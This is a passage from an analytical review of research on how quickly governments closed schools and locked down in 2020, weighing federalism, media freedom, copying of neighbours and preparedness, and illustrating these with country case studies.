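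Cronert found that the power of regional governments made no significant difference to when countries closed schools. He tested this because federal countries could be slower if each extra level of government adds a chance to block a decision. A country's score on a general index of political constraints and whether it had a presidential system also made no significant difference. His main outcome counts the first regional closure, which could hide slow national decisions, but his main results were very similar when he counted only national closures.

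One reason may be that emergency laws let national governments take over. *Evaluating Territorial Authority over Policy Responses to the Crisis* (Kleider and Toubeau, 2024) records who had legal authority over closures in 13 democracies in each month of 2020. Eight national governments took powers from their regions in the first wave, and five returned them in the summer. Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States left regional powers as they were. Australia and Germany relied instead on meetings at which national and regional leaders made binding decisions. Kleider and Toubeau suggest that such meetings can substitute for centralisation, though reaching consensus may take longer.

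They didn't test whether centralisation saved time. France shows that a centralised government can still be slow to decide to use its powers. The French government had full authority from 14 February, when it activated its national emergency plan, but it didn't close schools nationwide until 16 March.

More recent work uses the idea of institutional friction, the built-in obstacles that slow decisions until pressure forces a sudden large change. *Policy performance in crisis* (Shafi and Mallinson, 2025) measured the extent to which policy in 80 countries changed in such jumps during 2020. Its statistic runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when policy mostly stays the same but occasionally changes sharply. Countries with powerful regions averaged 0.85 and those with weak regions 0.86, so there was no sign that powerful regions added friction. The comparison may not be very sensitive, because the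 index doesn't change on most days in any country.

Shafi and Mallinson also report that federal countries had far more deaths, but their figures can't be right as labelled. They give the United States 351 deaths per thousand people, which would mean COVID-19 killed more than a third of Americans in 2020. The number matches the country's total deaths in thousands. If the other figures are also totals, the gap largely reflects the size of federations such as India, Brazil and the United States. The paper is therefore weak evidence that federalism increased deaths, and it provides no direct evidence on the response lag.

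### Free media

Free media could shorten the lag by telling voters how bad an outbreak is and making the outbreak harder for a government to ignore. *The Political Economy of Lockdown* (Besley and Dray, 2022) measured how strongly governments responded to rising deaths, using national lockdowns worldwide up to 1 May 2020. Overall, a doubling of reported deaths raised the likelihood of a lockdown by 15.5 percentage points, and this increase did not clearly differ between countries with free and censored media.

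Because governments may misreport deaths, Besley and Dray repeated the analysis using deaths predicted by an epidemic model as an instrument for reported deaths. In this version, a doubling of deaths raised the likelihood of a lockdown by 23 percentage points where the media were free and by 3 where they were censored. The difference between the two groups of governments was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the paper's summary says that only countries with free media responded to deaths. The evidence is stronger for the public, who cut their movements more as deaths rose if they had access to free media.

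A government that locks down before anyone has died shows no response to deaths in this analysis, even though its lag is short. Outbreaks began almost two weeks later in countries with censored media, so some of their governments may have acted on news from abroad. The review *COVID-19 and democracy* reports that Chiplunkar and Das found that democracies with freer media were slower to impose containment measures but more aggressive with health measures. Free media may make governments more sensitive to their own epidemics, but there is little evidence that they led governments to impose closures sooner.

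### What holds across the studies

The best-supported finding is that more capable states closed later. Cronert found this pattern for government effectiveness, and the studies in the previous section found it for epidemic preparedness and health system capacity. The main contrary result is Abdel-Motaal and Chun's unadjusted comparison.

Studies agree less about the effect of democracy. Cronert estimates that more democratic countries closed their schools 8 to 11 days sooner and better-run countries about 8 days later. Even if those estimates are exactly right, a country that is both would close its schools at most a few days sooner. Democracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of how fast a government acted.

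Cheibub and colleagues could not explain the differences among democracies, and tests of party ideology and federalism have left them largely unexplained. Most governments, whatever their political system, closed their schools around the same date in the middle of March. Domestic institutions can't explain that shared timing, though they might explain why one government closed its schools a week before another.

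## Testing whether governments copied one another

Governments with very different institutions may have closed their schools in the same fortnight because they were watching each other. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when a policy spreads because governments watch, copy or learn from each other. If diffusion was strong in 2020, a government's response lag depended partly on when its neighbours acted, so its own epidemic and constitution cannot fully explain the lag.

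### Why a government would copy

*The value conflict between freedom and security* lists four ways policies spread between governments: learning, competition, coercion and emulation. Competition and coercion fit early 2020 badly. Governments compete when they copy a policy that gives their rivals an advantage, such as a low flat tax that attracts foreign investors, but no country gained a competitive advantage by closing its schools. Coercion requires a powerful state or lender that can force a policy on others, and WHO has neither the money nor the sanctions to do that.

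A government learns from others when it adopts a policy because of its results abroad. This is usually slow. *Diffusion by Leadership* (2025), a study of WHO's influence on early pandemic policy, gives the example of a hospital financing reform that took 18 years to spread through the OECD. In March 2020 governments had hardly any time to learn this way, because the effects of a closure took more than a week to show up in the case numbers and most governments acted within two weeks of each other. The main exception was China, whose lockdowns had been running for a month when a joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts praised them at the end of February.

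Governments can emulate, or imitate, one another without waiting to see a policy's results. A government may suspect that another one knows something it doesn't, especially if the other country is similar. It may also want protection from blame. If it closes schools when its neighbours do, critics can't easily accuse it of acting late, and if the closures turn out to be a mistake, its neighbours will have made the same one.

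If governments copied one another, we would expect each to act when its peers did, whatever its own case numbers. *Diffusion by Leadership* counted 41 countries that adopted at least one of five measures (three kinds of closure and two kinds of travel restriction) before their first recorded case, on average more than two weeks before. But a government can react to another country's epidemic without copying its policy. El Salvador's president justified closing schools early by pointing to how unprepared Italy and South Korea were, which is an argument about the danger rather than about what other governments had done. Travel bans also make the most sense for a country that doesn't have the virus yet.

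### Neighbours' decisions in the OECD

Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, tested the prediction on 36 OECD countries between 15 January and 30 March 2020. They recorded when each country adopted five nationwide measures: school closures, workplace closures, cancelled public events, limits on internal movement and information campaigns. They divided the countries into six regions, four of them in Europe, and defined a country's exposure to a measure on a given day as the number of OECD members in its region that had already adopted it. They entered this number into a Cox model that counts days from a country's first case and adjusts for deaths, hospital beds, age, population density and several economic differences.

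A government's hazard of adopting a measure rose by 32% (95% confidence interval 13% to 54%) for each country in its region that had already adopted it. These effects multiply, so with five earlier adopters the hazard was about four times (1.32⁵) what it would have been with none.

By contrast, there is no sign that governments sped up as their own deaths rose. The estimated effect is in the opposite direction, with one more death per 100,000 people multiplying the hazard by 0.097. One death per 100,000 was a large number at the time; Britain had about half that when it locked down. For a difference of 0.1 deaths per 100,000, the hazard ratio is 0.79, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 1.03 calculated from the published standard error. Using confirmed cases in place of deaths left the main results unchanged.

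Stronger democracies started later. Each additional point on a 100-point democracy scale lowers the hazard by 6%, and a difference of nine points, the standard deviation among these countries, lowers it by 43%. Sebhatu and colleagues understate this result in an article for general readers, where they describe stronger democracies as 6% slower. The result conflicts with Cronert's finding that democracy sped up school closures. The main model doesn't measure how effective a country's civil service is, so the democracy score may reflect some of the delay that Cronert attributed to capable bureaucracies.

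The stronger democracies also responded more to their neighbours. The next table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how much one more adopter in the region raised the hazard.

| Democracy score | Increase in the hazard per additional adopter |
|---|---|
| 74 (one standard deviation below average) | About 22% |
| 83 (average) | About 38% |
| 92 (one standard deviation above average) | About 55% |

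Sebhatu and colleagues had not expected this result, which may be partly an artefact. If two groups of countries finish at about the same time but one starts from a lower hazard, that group's hazard must rise more steeply. The group will then seem more sensitive to any of the many things that grew during March, including the number of neighbours with closed schools.

### Neighbours or the calendar

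The same difficulty affects the main result, because the number of earlier adopters can only rise and so partly tracks the date. A country that found its first case in late January reached the tenth day after it in early February, when hardly any OECD government had closed anything. A country that found its first case on 5 March reached its tenth day on 15 March, when many had. The second country was much more likely to close its schools on that day, and this can appear in the model as the influence of its neighbours. But by then its government had also seen what was happening in the hospitals of northern Italy and heard WHO call the outbreak a pandemic.

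To check for this, Sebhatu and colleagues added a variable for the period after WHO's announcement, and the main results held. But as with Siedschlag and Yan's estimate, a single step on 11 March can't represent alarm that grew every day. They also replaced the regional count with a count of adopters in the whole OECD and found a weaker effect per country. That would happen if governments watch their neighbours most closely, but it would also happen if both counts were only tracking the date, because a country could have up to 35 earlier adopters in the OECD and no more than nine in its region.

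One flaw probably works in the other direction, because it tends to hide any real influence between neighbours. The regions follow the United Nations' classification, which puts Italy in Southern Europe and Austria in Western Europe. Italy's closures therefore add nothing to Austria's exposure, although the two countries share a border, while Canada's closures do add to Chile's.

A cleaner test would compare countries on the same calendar day, to control for news that reached every government, and check whether governments acted sooner when more of their neighbours had already acted. Cronert's comparison of countries with the same first-case date works like this, but he used it to study domestic institutions. Even this test would not control for regional news. The scenes from Lombardy presumably frightened Austrians more than Chileans, and Austrians had more reason to be frightened because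 infected people were crossing their border.

Governments could also have acted alike because they had similar plans. *The value conflict between freedom and security* points out that some national pandemic plans included school closures but not border closures, so similar timing is weaker evidence of copying for school closures than for border closures.

### WHO's call and the neighbours' example

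*Diffusion by Leadership* tries to separate WHO's influence from that of other governments. It uses one Cox model for each of its five measures and counts time from when a country's region reaches ten cases, so governments that acted before their own first case stay in the sample. Each model includes the number of countries that had adopted the measure, both worldwide and in the region, the worldwide totals of cases and deaths, and a variable for the five days from 11 March.

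According to the paper, WHO had recommended closing schools and workplaces and cancelling events, but discouraged restrictions on domestic and international travel. During those five days, the hazard of adoption rose clearly for the three recommended measures but not for the two travel restrictions. If panic alone had caused the rise, the hazard should have risen for all five.

The design is clever, but the result has other explanations. Many governments already had travel bans by 11 March, because these usually came early, and school closures were the obvious next step. Italy had also just closed its schools and then shut down public life, so governments copying Italy would have made the same choices as governments obeying WHO. The advice was also milder than "recommended" suggests. In its report, the mission told countries with outbreaks to plan for and simulate school closures, to be used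 "as needed".

The results for copying are more consistent. Governments tended to adopt each of the five measures faster when more governments had already adopted it, both worldwide and in their region, and some of the largest effects were for travel restrictions. Governments were evidently not just following WHO, which had advised against those restrictions. The models also control for WHO's announcement, so it can't account for the link between governments.

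They do less to rule out a general rise in alarm. Worldwide deaths are a sensible measure of alarm, and they did speed up adoption, but they can't capture all of the alarm. The design also provides fewer comparisons than its number of countries suggests. All countries in a region start on the same date, so on any day of the count they share the same worldwide totals and the same position relative to 11 March. The model can estimate the effects of those totals and that timing only by comparing the few regions with one another.

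### Tightening spread but loosening did not

*Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) followed OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022 and related each country's stringency index to its neighbours' measures in the preceding days. Countries tended to tighten their rules after their neighbours did, but there was no detectable effect when neighbours loosened theirs.

*Policy emulation and government intervention*, Curini's article for the free-market think tank IREF, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. When a country's own deaths per million rose by one standard deviation, its stringency index then rose modestly. When its neighbours' average stringency rose by one standard deviation, its index then rose about twice as much. Policies spread from the nearest countries rather than from those that had controlled the virus best, which suggests that governments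 were imitating more than learning.

The asymmetry between tightening and loosening helps distinguish copying from shared news. Neighbouring countries' epidemics often receded together as well as growing together, so if shared conditions were the only reason their policies moved in step, the policies should also have moved in step when governments loosened them. Protection from blame explains the difference better, since a leader who keeps schools closed a week too long probably risks less blame than one who reopens them a week before an outbreak. But shared news could also produce some of the asymmetry without any copying, because a new variant or a collapsing hospital system next door can alarm several governments within days, while an improvement becomes apparent gradually and at different times. The estimates also average over more than two years, so they may not reflect how much governments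 relied on their neighbours in the first fortnight of strict measures.

Curini offers three reasons why governments kept restrictions in place. Emergency committees and prominent experts owed their influence to the emergency. Officials and the public overestimated the risk of reopening and underestimated the harm of closing schools. Leaders who had defended strict rules didn't want to look inconsistent. He concludes that governments probably kept restrictions too strict for too long. He may be right, but that depends on how much harm the restrictions did and how many infections they prevented, which a study of how policies spread doesn't measure.

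The pattern was stronger in countries with weaker institutions. Curini gives the example of the 2020–21 ski season, when Switzerland opened its resorts because it trusted itself to handle a surge, while Italy kept its own closed. This seems to conflict with Sebhatu and colleagues' finding that the strongest democracies followed their neighbours most, but both could be true because democracy and administrative quality are different. Leaders who face elections may copy neighbouring countries to avoid unflattering comparisons, while a capable civil service gives leaders evidence of their own to rely on. Alternatively, the democracy result may just reflect the late start described above.

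### Which ties carried the policies

*Contagious COVID-19 Policies* (Mistur, Givens and Matisoff, 2020) used daily data from 2020 to test whether governments copied countries with which they shared various ties. It found that governments copied their geographic neighbours, countries with similar political systems and countries with related languages.

Only the first of these held up in a closely related study. *The Sincerest Form of Flattery* (Givens and Mistur, 2020) tested whether nationalist governments copied each other, and included the other ties for comparison. When the neighbours' average stringency index was ten points higher, a country's own index was about six points higher the next day. Similarity to other nationalist governments also mattered, but trade, political similarity and language made no clear difference. The sample may explain some of the disagreement between the studies,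 since adding the other ties to the model reduced it from 118 countries to 77.

Both studies use fixed-effects models, which give each country its own constant to absorb everything about it that doesn't change. In simplified form, the second one is

S(i, t) = a(i) + b × P(i, t−1) + other factors

where S(i, t) is country i's index on day t, a(i) is its constant, and P(i, t−1) is its neighbours' average index the day before. The estimate of b is 0.59.

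Now suppose that no government copies any other, and that every index simply follows a worldwide level of alarm, m(t):

S(i, t) = a(i) + m(t)

The neighbours' average on the previous day is then a constant plus m(t−1). Alarm changes little from one day to the next, so m(t−1) is almost the same as m(t), and the model would estimate b at close to 1, indicating nearly perfect copying even though no government had copied another. Adding a separate constant for each date would remove m(t), but the published equation doesn't have one. Givens and Mistur acknowledge that changes in official advice or public pressure over time could bias their results, and that their method of pairing countries can exaggerate copying.

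Their results contain some evidence against a purely worldwide cause. Worldwide alarm would raise the index of a country's political and linguistic peers as much as that of its neighbours, yet only the indices of neighbours and fellow nationalists helped to predict its policy. At least part of the cause was therefore regional. Governments could have feared an outbreak across the border rather than copied their neighbours. Neighbours' cases per person made no clear difference in the model, but case counts were a poor guide to outbreaks in early 2020, so this only partly rules out that explanation.

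*Policy diffusion theory, evidence-informed public health, and public health political science*, a review of the field, found evidence of diffusion in 34 of 39 articles, including those by Sebhatu and colleagues and by Givens and Mistur. Public health policies may spread that readily, but methods that mistake shared causes for copying would produce a similar result.

Governments probably copied their neighbours. Copying appears in studies with different samples and methods, it extends to travel bans that WHO advised against, and the asymmetry between tightening and loosening is hard to explain entirely without it. How much they copied is much less certain. Sebhatu and colleagues' 32% and Givens and Mistur's six points out of ten both include some effect of shared news, of unknown size, so they are more likely too high than too low.

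### How all governments can be late together

Ten hypothetical governments face the same epidemic. Government A acts when its hospitals fill up. B acts the day after one other government has acted, C the day after two others have, and so on up to J, which waits for nine. If A acts on 1 March, J acts on 10 March, and if A waits another week, J acts on 17 March.

In both cases the governments act in the same order, with the same gaps between them. A researcher comparing the ten would find the same fast and slow countries and the same explanations for the differences, even though everyone had lost a week in the second case. Comparisons between countries therefore can't detect a delay that all of them shared.

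A small difference in one government's caution can also determine whether the others act in March or much later. If B waits for two governments to act instead of one, nobody follows A, and the others do nothing until their own hospitals fill up.

For others to follow, the first mover also has to be a government they see as comparable to their own. Italy locked down 46 days after Wuhan, and much of Europe followed Italy within a fortnight. The virus had spread much further in Europe by then, which explains some of the difference in speed. But a lockdown in a European democracy was probably a more persuasive example to other European governments than one in a Chinese city, and it made inaction harder to justify to their own citizens.

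Governments that copied one another closed down at around the same date, whatever stage their own epidemics had reached. This helped countries that the virus reached late, because they closed down when they had few infections. It didn't help Italy, which had no European example to follow. Many late-hit countries may therefore have had short lags more because other governments had already acted than because their own were fast.

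It also means that 180 national responses contain much less information than 180 independent ones would. If the timing of any two governments has a correlation of ρ, then n governments tell us as much about the average response as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 180 governments and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to between nine and ten. The true correlation is unknown, and the formula treats all pairs of countries alike, which they weren't. But most of the confidence intervals in this literature assume that countries decided independently. Even Sebhatu and colleagues' interval does, since it allows for links between the decisions of one government but not between those of different governments, so it is probably too narrow if their conclusion is right.

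## Checking the numbers against what fast and slow governments did

A government can copy its neighbours only after one of them has acted. In January 2020 Taiwan and South Korea had only China to watch, yet both were screening travellers within days of the first report from Wuhan. Their decisions, and those of New Zealand, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, show that in some countries most of the response lag passed before anyone had found the virus spreading, while in others the government knew it was spreading but hesitated.

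### Taiwan

Taiwan's health authority began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day WHO learned of the outbreak. From 5 January, according to *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies*, it screened people with fever or respiratory symptoms for 26 viruses if they had been in Wuhan in the previous two weeks. It also sent two experts to Wuhan, according to *Effectiveness of Epidemic Preventive Policies and Hospital Strategies in Combating COVID-19 Outbreak*. On 15 January it put the new disease in the same legal category as Ebola. On 20 January it activated its Central Epidemic Command Center, which could direct resources across ministries and companies. Doctors confirmed Taiwan's first case the next day.

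Taiwan's government began preparing for future outbreaks after SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, hit the island hard in 2003. It set up a standing command structure the following year, and Taiwan's airports had used infrared cameras to check passengers for fever ever since. In the first 50 days of the COVID-19 outbreak, the command centre coordinated more than 100 actions, including quarantine, contact tracing and mask rationing.

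Very little of this raises the stringency index. On 7 February Taiwan barred foreigners who had recently been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao, as *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation* records. That is level 3 on the travel scale, worth 75, and a national information campaign is worth 100. With nothing else in force the index would be

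(75 + 100) / 9 = 19.4

Taiwan also extended the winter school holiday by two weeks. If a coder counted this as closing all schools, the index would rise to 30.6 and fall back when term began. These figures come from applying the published scales and may differ from OxCGRT's own scores. *The Use of Digital Tools to Mitigate the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that by 6 September 2020 Taiwan had recorded seven deaths and had never had a national lockdown. A time-to-event model with a threshold of 50 or 80 would classify Taiwan as not yet having responded, the same as a country that had ignored the virus.

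Published figures for Taiwan's speed can mislead. *Suppression of the alpha, delta, and omicron variants of SARS-Cov-2 in Taiwan* reports that Taiwan took one day from China's first reported case to "any border closure", while 49 other countries and territories took an average of 49.8 days. Counted from the first domestic case, Taiwan's lag was −21 days and the others' average was 6. But 21 days before Taiwan's first case was 31 December, when Taiwan began the health checks but closed nothing. *Containing COVID-19 Among 627,386 Persons in Contact With the Diamond Princess* dates the first entry restriction to 28 January, a week after the first case. Using that date, Taiwan's lag from its own first case is about average, but its lag from China's first report is still some three weeks shorter than the others' average.

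### South Korea

South Korea began screening travellers from Wuhan on 3 January, 17 days before its first case. As *Navigating the dual dilemma between lives, rights and livelihoods* describes, it had founded its disease control agency after SARS and strengthened it after an outbreak of MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) killed 38 people in 2015. The agency gained authority to coordinate ministries in a health emergency, and a legal change let it collect personal data for contact tracing without a court's approval. Shortly before the news from Wuhan, its experts had rehearsed their response to an unforeseen outbreak.

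The most useful reform concerned testing. In 2015 the national agency at first ran every MERS test itself. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* reports that 17 regional laboratories joined it on 30 May, five commercial ones on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. The number of tests kept rising in early June while cases were already falling, because the laboratories had fallen behind. According to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, South Koreans concluded that a patient who is diagnosed late can become a super-spreader without anyone knowing.

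In January 2020 the South Korean authorities therefore opened a fast-track approval for commercial test kits, and they had authorised kits available by 4 February. *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management* puts daily capacity above 15,000 tests before the end of February. The country soon needed that capacity, because an outbreak centred on the Shincheonji Church of Jesus made it the second most affected in the world late that month. Early screening had evidently missed the infections that started the outbreak, but mass testing let the authorities trace the cases without ordering the whole population to stay at home.

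The MERS reforms only partly suited COVID-19. MERS had spread mainly inside hospitals, so most of the reforms dealt with infection control there. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* credits these laws with the effective start of the COVID-19 response, but parliament had to pass more to deal with an epidemic in the wider community.

### New Zealand

New Zealand also had very few deaths, and its stringency index peaked at 96. When Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced on 23 March that a lockdown would begin in two days, the country had 102 cases and nobody had died. She pointed out that Italy had once had 102 cases too.

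New Zealand's existing pandemic plan was written for influenza and aimed mainly to slow an epidemic. The government decided to try to eliminate the virus instead. It had good reason to think this was feasible, because New Zealand is an island state and had closed its border to almost all foreigners on 19 March, so the virus might stay out once it was gone. The country also had few intensive-care beds for its population, which made merely slowing the epidemic unattractive.

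Low case numbers were an argument for locking down at once because they made an end foreseeable. If a lockdown halves the number of infections every week, reducing N infections to a single one takes

log₂(N) weeks

If infections halve every week, 200 take 7.6 weeks to fall to one, and 200,000 take 17.6. New Zealand had 205 reported cases on the day its lockdown began. It kept the strictest rules for just under five weeks and slightly looser ones for about two more. Actual infections surely exceeded reported cases, and the halving time is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why waiting for more cases would not have made the choice easier. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* cites estimates that New Zealand had fewer deaths than in a normal year.

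The government moved so quickly that it did not yet have the proper legal order in place. In August 2020 the High Court ruled that the instruction to stay at home had been justified but unlawful for its first nine days, because the health order then in force did not require it. The trackers date the lockdown from its first evening, when nearly everybody obeyed it. A government more worried about its legal position might have waited for the proper order and had a longer lag.

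### Where Italy and Britain lost their days

Italy ordered its population to stay at home 38 days after its first confirmed case, and Britain did so after 52 days. The two governments were slow at different stages.

| Stage | Italy | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case to first known infection caught in the country | 21 days | 28 days |
| From then to the first measures keeping healthy people apart | 2 days | 17 days |
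| From then to a national stay-at-home order | 15 days | 7 days |
| Total | 38 days | 52 days |

The measures in the second row are the lockdown of eleven Italian towns on 23 February and the British government's advice on 16 March to avoid unnecessary contact.

Italy declared a state of emergency on 31 January, but for the next three weeks it looked for the virus in the wrong people, because doctors were supposed to test patients with a link to China. On 20 February an anaesthetist in Codogno, a town in Lombardy, tested a man with severe pneumonia although the rules did not call for it, and discovered an epidemic that had been growing for weeks. The government then took only two days to seal off the towns around him. An emergency decree of 23 February let the prime minister impose further restrictions without waiting for parliament.

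Extending the rules to the rest of the country took much longer. On 3 March the government's scientific committee advised it to seal off Nembro and Alzano Lombardo, two towns near Bergamo. The national government and the region of Lombardy both had the legal power to do so, but neither used it, and they later disputed whose job it had been. The towns stayed open until the government locked down all of Lombardy on 8 March. A draft of the lockdown decree had leaked the evening before, and some people caught trains south before it took effect. The national lockdown followed on 9 March.

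Britain took 17 days to act after finding a local infection, while Italy took two. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry, reported on political decision-making in November 2025, and its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* finds that limited testing and poor surveillance kept decision-makers from seeing how far the virus had spread. It was not clear until 13 March that there were several times as many cases as they had thought. That delay accounts for 14 of the 17 days in the table, and the government took another three to issue its advice. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the Inquiry's later report on testing found that Britain had a reliable test in January but lacked the coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely, and by March had to suspend most testing in the community.

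Poor data do not fully excuse the UK's slow response. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in a statement on its *Module 2 Report* that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew the "reasonable worst case", in which up to 80% of the population would be infected. She called February "a lost month", as the Independent Panel had when describing the global response. The Inquiry also blames misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared.

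#### Advice, cabinet and law in Britain

SAGE, the government's emergency committee of scientists, met on 22 January, nine days before the first British cases, but did not use the time to plan a lockdown. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that a national lockdown was a "very big new idea". Reed (2023) reports in *Lockdown was 'very radical thing to do'* that Whitty thought it very difficult for independent scientists to start planning one unless a senior politician asked them to. Ministers were waiting for scientific advice, but the Inquiry found that they had not given SAGE clearly stated objectives.

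Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that the advice changed in mid-March because the doubling time proved to be three days instead of six or seven (quoted on the blog julesandjames, 2023). But according to Pellis and colleagues, the advisers were still assuming five to six days on 20 March. If so, the shorter doubling time can't explain the advice of 16 March, though it may explain why a lockdown followed so soon. The revised number of cases, which Vallance also mentioned, is a better explanation for the 16 March advice.

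The UK cabinet was often sidelined, and the Inquiry describes the culture at the centre of government as "toxic and chaotic". Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, explains that new ministerial groups replaced the established reporting line in mid-March, just as scientific advice became most urgent, and that Vallance found it hard to tell how the science was reaching ministers. This disorder alone doesn't explain the delay. The Welsh cabinet was fully engaged and decided mostly by consensus, but Wales locked down on the same day as England. The Inquiry found that the devolved governments had relied too much on London to lead, so a well-run cabinet made little difference to the date.

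Lack of legal power can't explain the delay either, because English ministers issued the lockdown regulations under a public health law from 1984. The prime minister told people to stay at home on 23 March, but the regulations didn't take effect until 26 March, so the response lag is 52 days measured to the instruction and 55 measured to the regulations. The Inquiry found that confusion between advice and law continued throughout the pandemic and in some cases made enforcement practically impossible.

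The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which would have cut the lag before the stay-at-home order to 45 days. It estimates that this would have saved about 23,000 lives in England. It also thought that even earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. With no lockdown, there would be no lag to measure, and Britain would look like a country that failed to act.

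### The United States and the failed test

The United States and South Korea each confirmed their first case on 20 January and had an authorised test on 4 February, but their responses differed after that.

The American kits came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Many state laboratories could not get valid results from them, and the CDC later traced the problem to contamination in one component and poor design in another. Hospital and university laboratories had their own tests, but the declaration of a public health emergency on 31 January meant they needed emergency authorisation to use them. The regulator relaxed the rules on 29 February, 25 days after it had approved the CDC's test. If infections in American cities were doubling every three days, as they did in much of Europe, they would have doubled eight times in those 25 days.

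South Korea and the United States had emergency procedures for approving tests that were similar on paper. South Korea used its procedure to bring in several manufacturers quickly, while the American one made the country dependent on a single test for most of a month. Both countries would count as prepared under a variable that records only whether a country had such a procedure.

The next delay came from the division of powers. The president could restrict entry from abroad, and did so for travellers from China from 2 February, but states and cities were responsible for ordering schools to close or people to stay at home. The president declared a national emergency on 13 March and issued advice on avoiding gatherings on 16 March. California gave the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March, and most states followed within three weeks, but a few never did. Counted from the first case,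 the American response lag is 13 days to an entry ban, 56 to national advice and 59 to the first state's order, with no figure for a national order because there never was one.

### Experience of an earlier epidemic

Taiwan and South Korea suggest that governments respond faster if they have recently handled a dangerous epidemic badly. Cross-country regressions give this some support. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* found that countries with SARS experience had better outcomes. It cites Ru and colleagues, who concluded from Google searches and containment policies that these countries also responded earlier. *Effective COVID-19 Control*, a comparison of responses in Asia, found that Hong Kong, Taiwan, Vietnam and Singapore were much quicker at the start than mainland China. All five had experienced SARS outbreaks, so that experience can't explain the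 difference.

China does look faster when compared with its own past. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* dates the onset of SARS to 16 November 2002 and says a nationwide response began only after a second outbreak in April 2003, at least four and a half months later. It dates the start of the COVID-19 outbreak to 8 December 2019. The central government set up a joint control mechanism 44 days after that, and Wuhan went into lockdown after 46. This comparison controls for whatever stayed the same in China, but not for 17 years of improvements in laboratories and communication. COVID-19 also spread more easily than SARS, which may have forced a decision sooner.

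Geography is a bigger problem for the regressions. Apart from Canada, every place with a large SARS outbreak was in East or Southeast Asia, close to Wuhan and with more travel links to it. Governments there had good reason to act early, in January 2020, regardless of their experience with SARS. Thailand had only imported SARS cases, yet it found the first COVID-19 case outside China. Canada had more than 40 SARS deaths and founded a national public health agency as a result, but it introduced its COVID-19 restrictions in mid-March 2020, at about the same time as most other countries. This is weak evidence because it comes from one country, but no other country lets us separate the effect of SARS experience from the effect of being in Asia.

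The result also depends on the policy threshold. In Ma and colleagues' data, the governments that took their first measure earliest were mostly Asian, but they took the longest to get from their first case to an index above 80. Experience would therefore appear to speed governments up in a regression of the time to a first measure, but could appear to slow the same governments down in a regression of the time to a strict lockdown.

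Experience of epidemics alone didn't make South Korea respond quickly to COVID-19. *Lessons Learned from Battling COVID-19* points out that the country had also responded poorly to SARS and the 2009 H1N1 influenza before it handled MERS badly in 2015. After MERS, it changed its laws, its laboratories and the authority of its disease control agency. The public may have changed too. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* cites a poll in which more South Koreans followed health advice in 2020 than in 2015. A yes-or-no variable for past epidemics can't distinguish countries that reformed after an epidemic from those that were frightened by one but didn't reform.

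### Preparedness scores

The Global Health Security Index, the source of Siedschlag and Yan's capacity score, appeared in October 2019. It ranked the United States first of 195 countries, the United Kingdom second, South Korea ninth, Italy 31st and New Zealand 35th. It did not include Taiwan.

The studies in earlier sections found that better prepared countries closed their schools later, although they tended to find their first case sooner. The finding about first cases is uncertain. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* looked only at cases linked to travel from China, up to 20 February 2020, and found no correlation between preparedness and the time to detection. It also compared preparedness with deaths per million people. The correlation was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a separate review by outside experts that WHO organises.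 These correlations are weak, and they show better prepared countries having slightly more deaths, the opposite of what good preparation should produce.

Later data reversed the correlation between the index and deaths per person. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and Britain. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Some of this reversal may have little to do with preparedness. The first wave struck Western Europe, where scores are high, and mostly spared Eastern Europe, which had its worst months the following winter.

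Official death counts also help explain the odd early results, because a country with weak laboratories misses many of its COVID-19 deaths and so appears to have done well. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* examined first-wave excess deaths that official counts had not attributed to COVID-19. The score for detecting outbreaks was the only part of the index that consistently predicted these deaths across the paper's methods.

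*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for the missing deaths, and then for age, because better prepared countries tend to have older populations. The table shows how much the death rate changes for each additional 10% on the index, among countries with the same income per person. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths.

| Death rate | Days since first reported case | Ratio | 95% interval |
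|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 300 | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 300 | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 300 | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 100 | 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.95 |

Correcting for uncounted deaths changes the result more than correcting for age. After both corrections, countries that scored higher on the preparedness index tended to have fewer deaths, so the early conclusion that the index was useless, or worse, was probably wrong.

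However, the estimate for the first 100 days probably overstates the benefit of preparedness. The count starts from the first reported case, and a well-prepared country may detect that case earlier in its epidemic than a poorly prepared one. Its 100 days then include more of the period before deaths begin to rise. This bias should fade as the period gets longer, and the estimated benefit does shrink, from 16% at day 100 to 10% at day 300.

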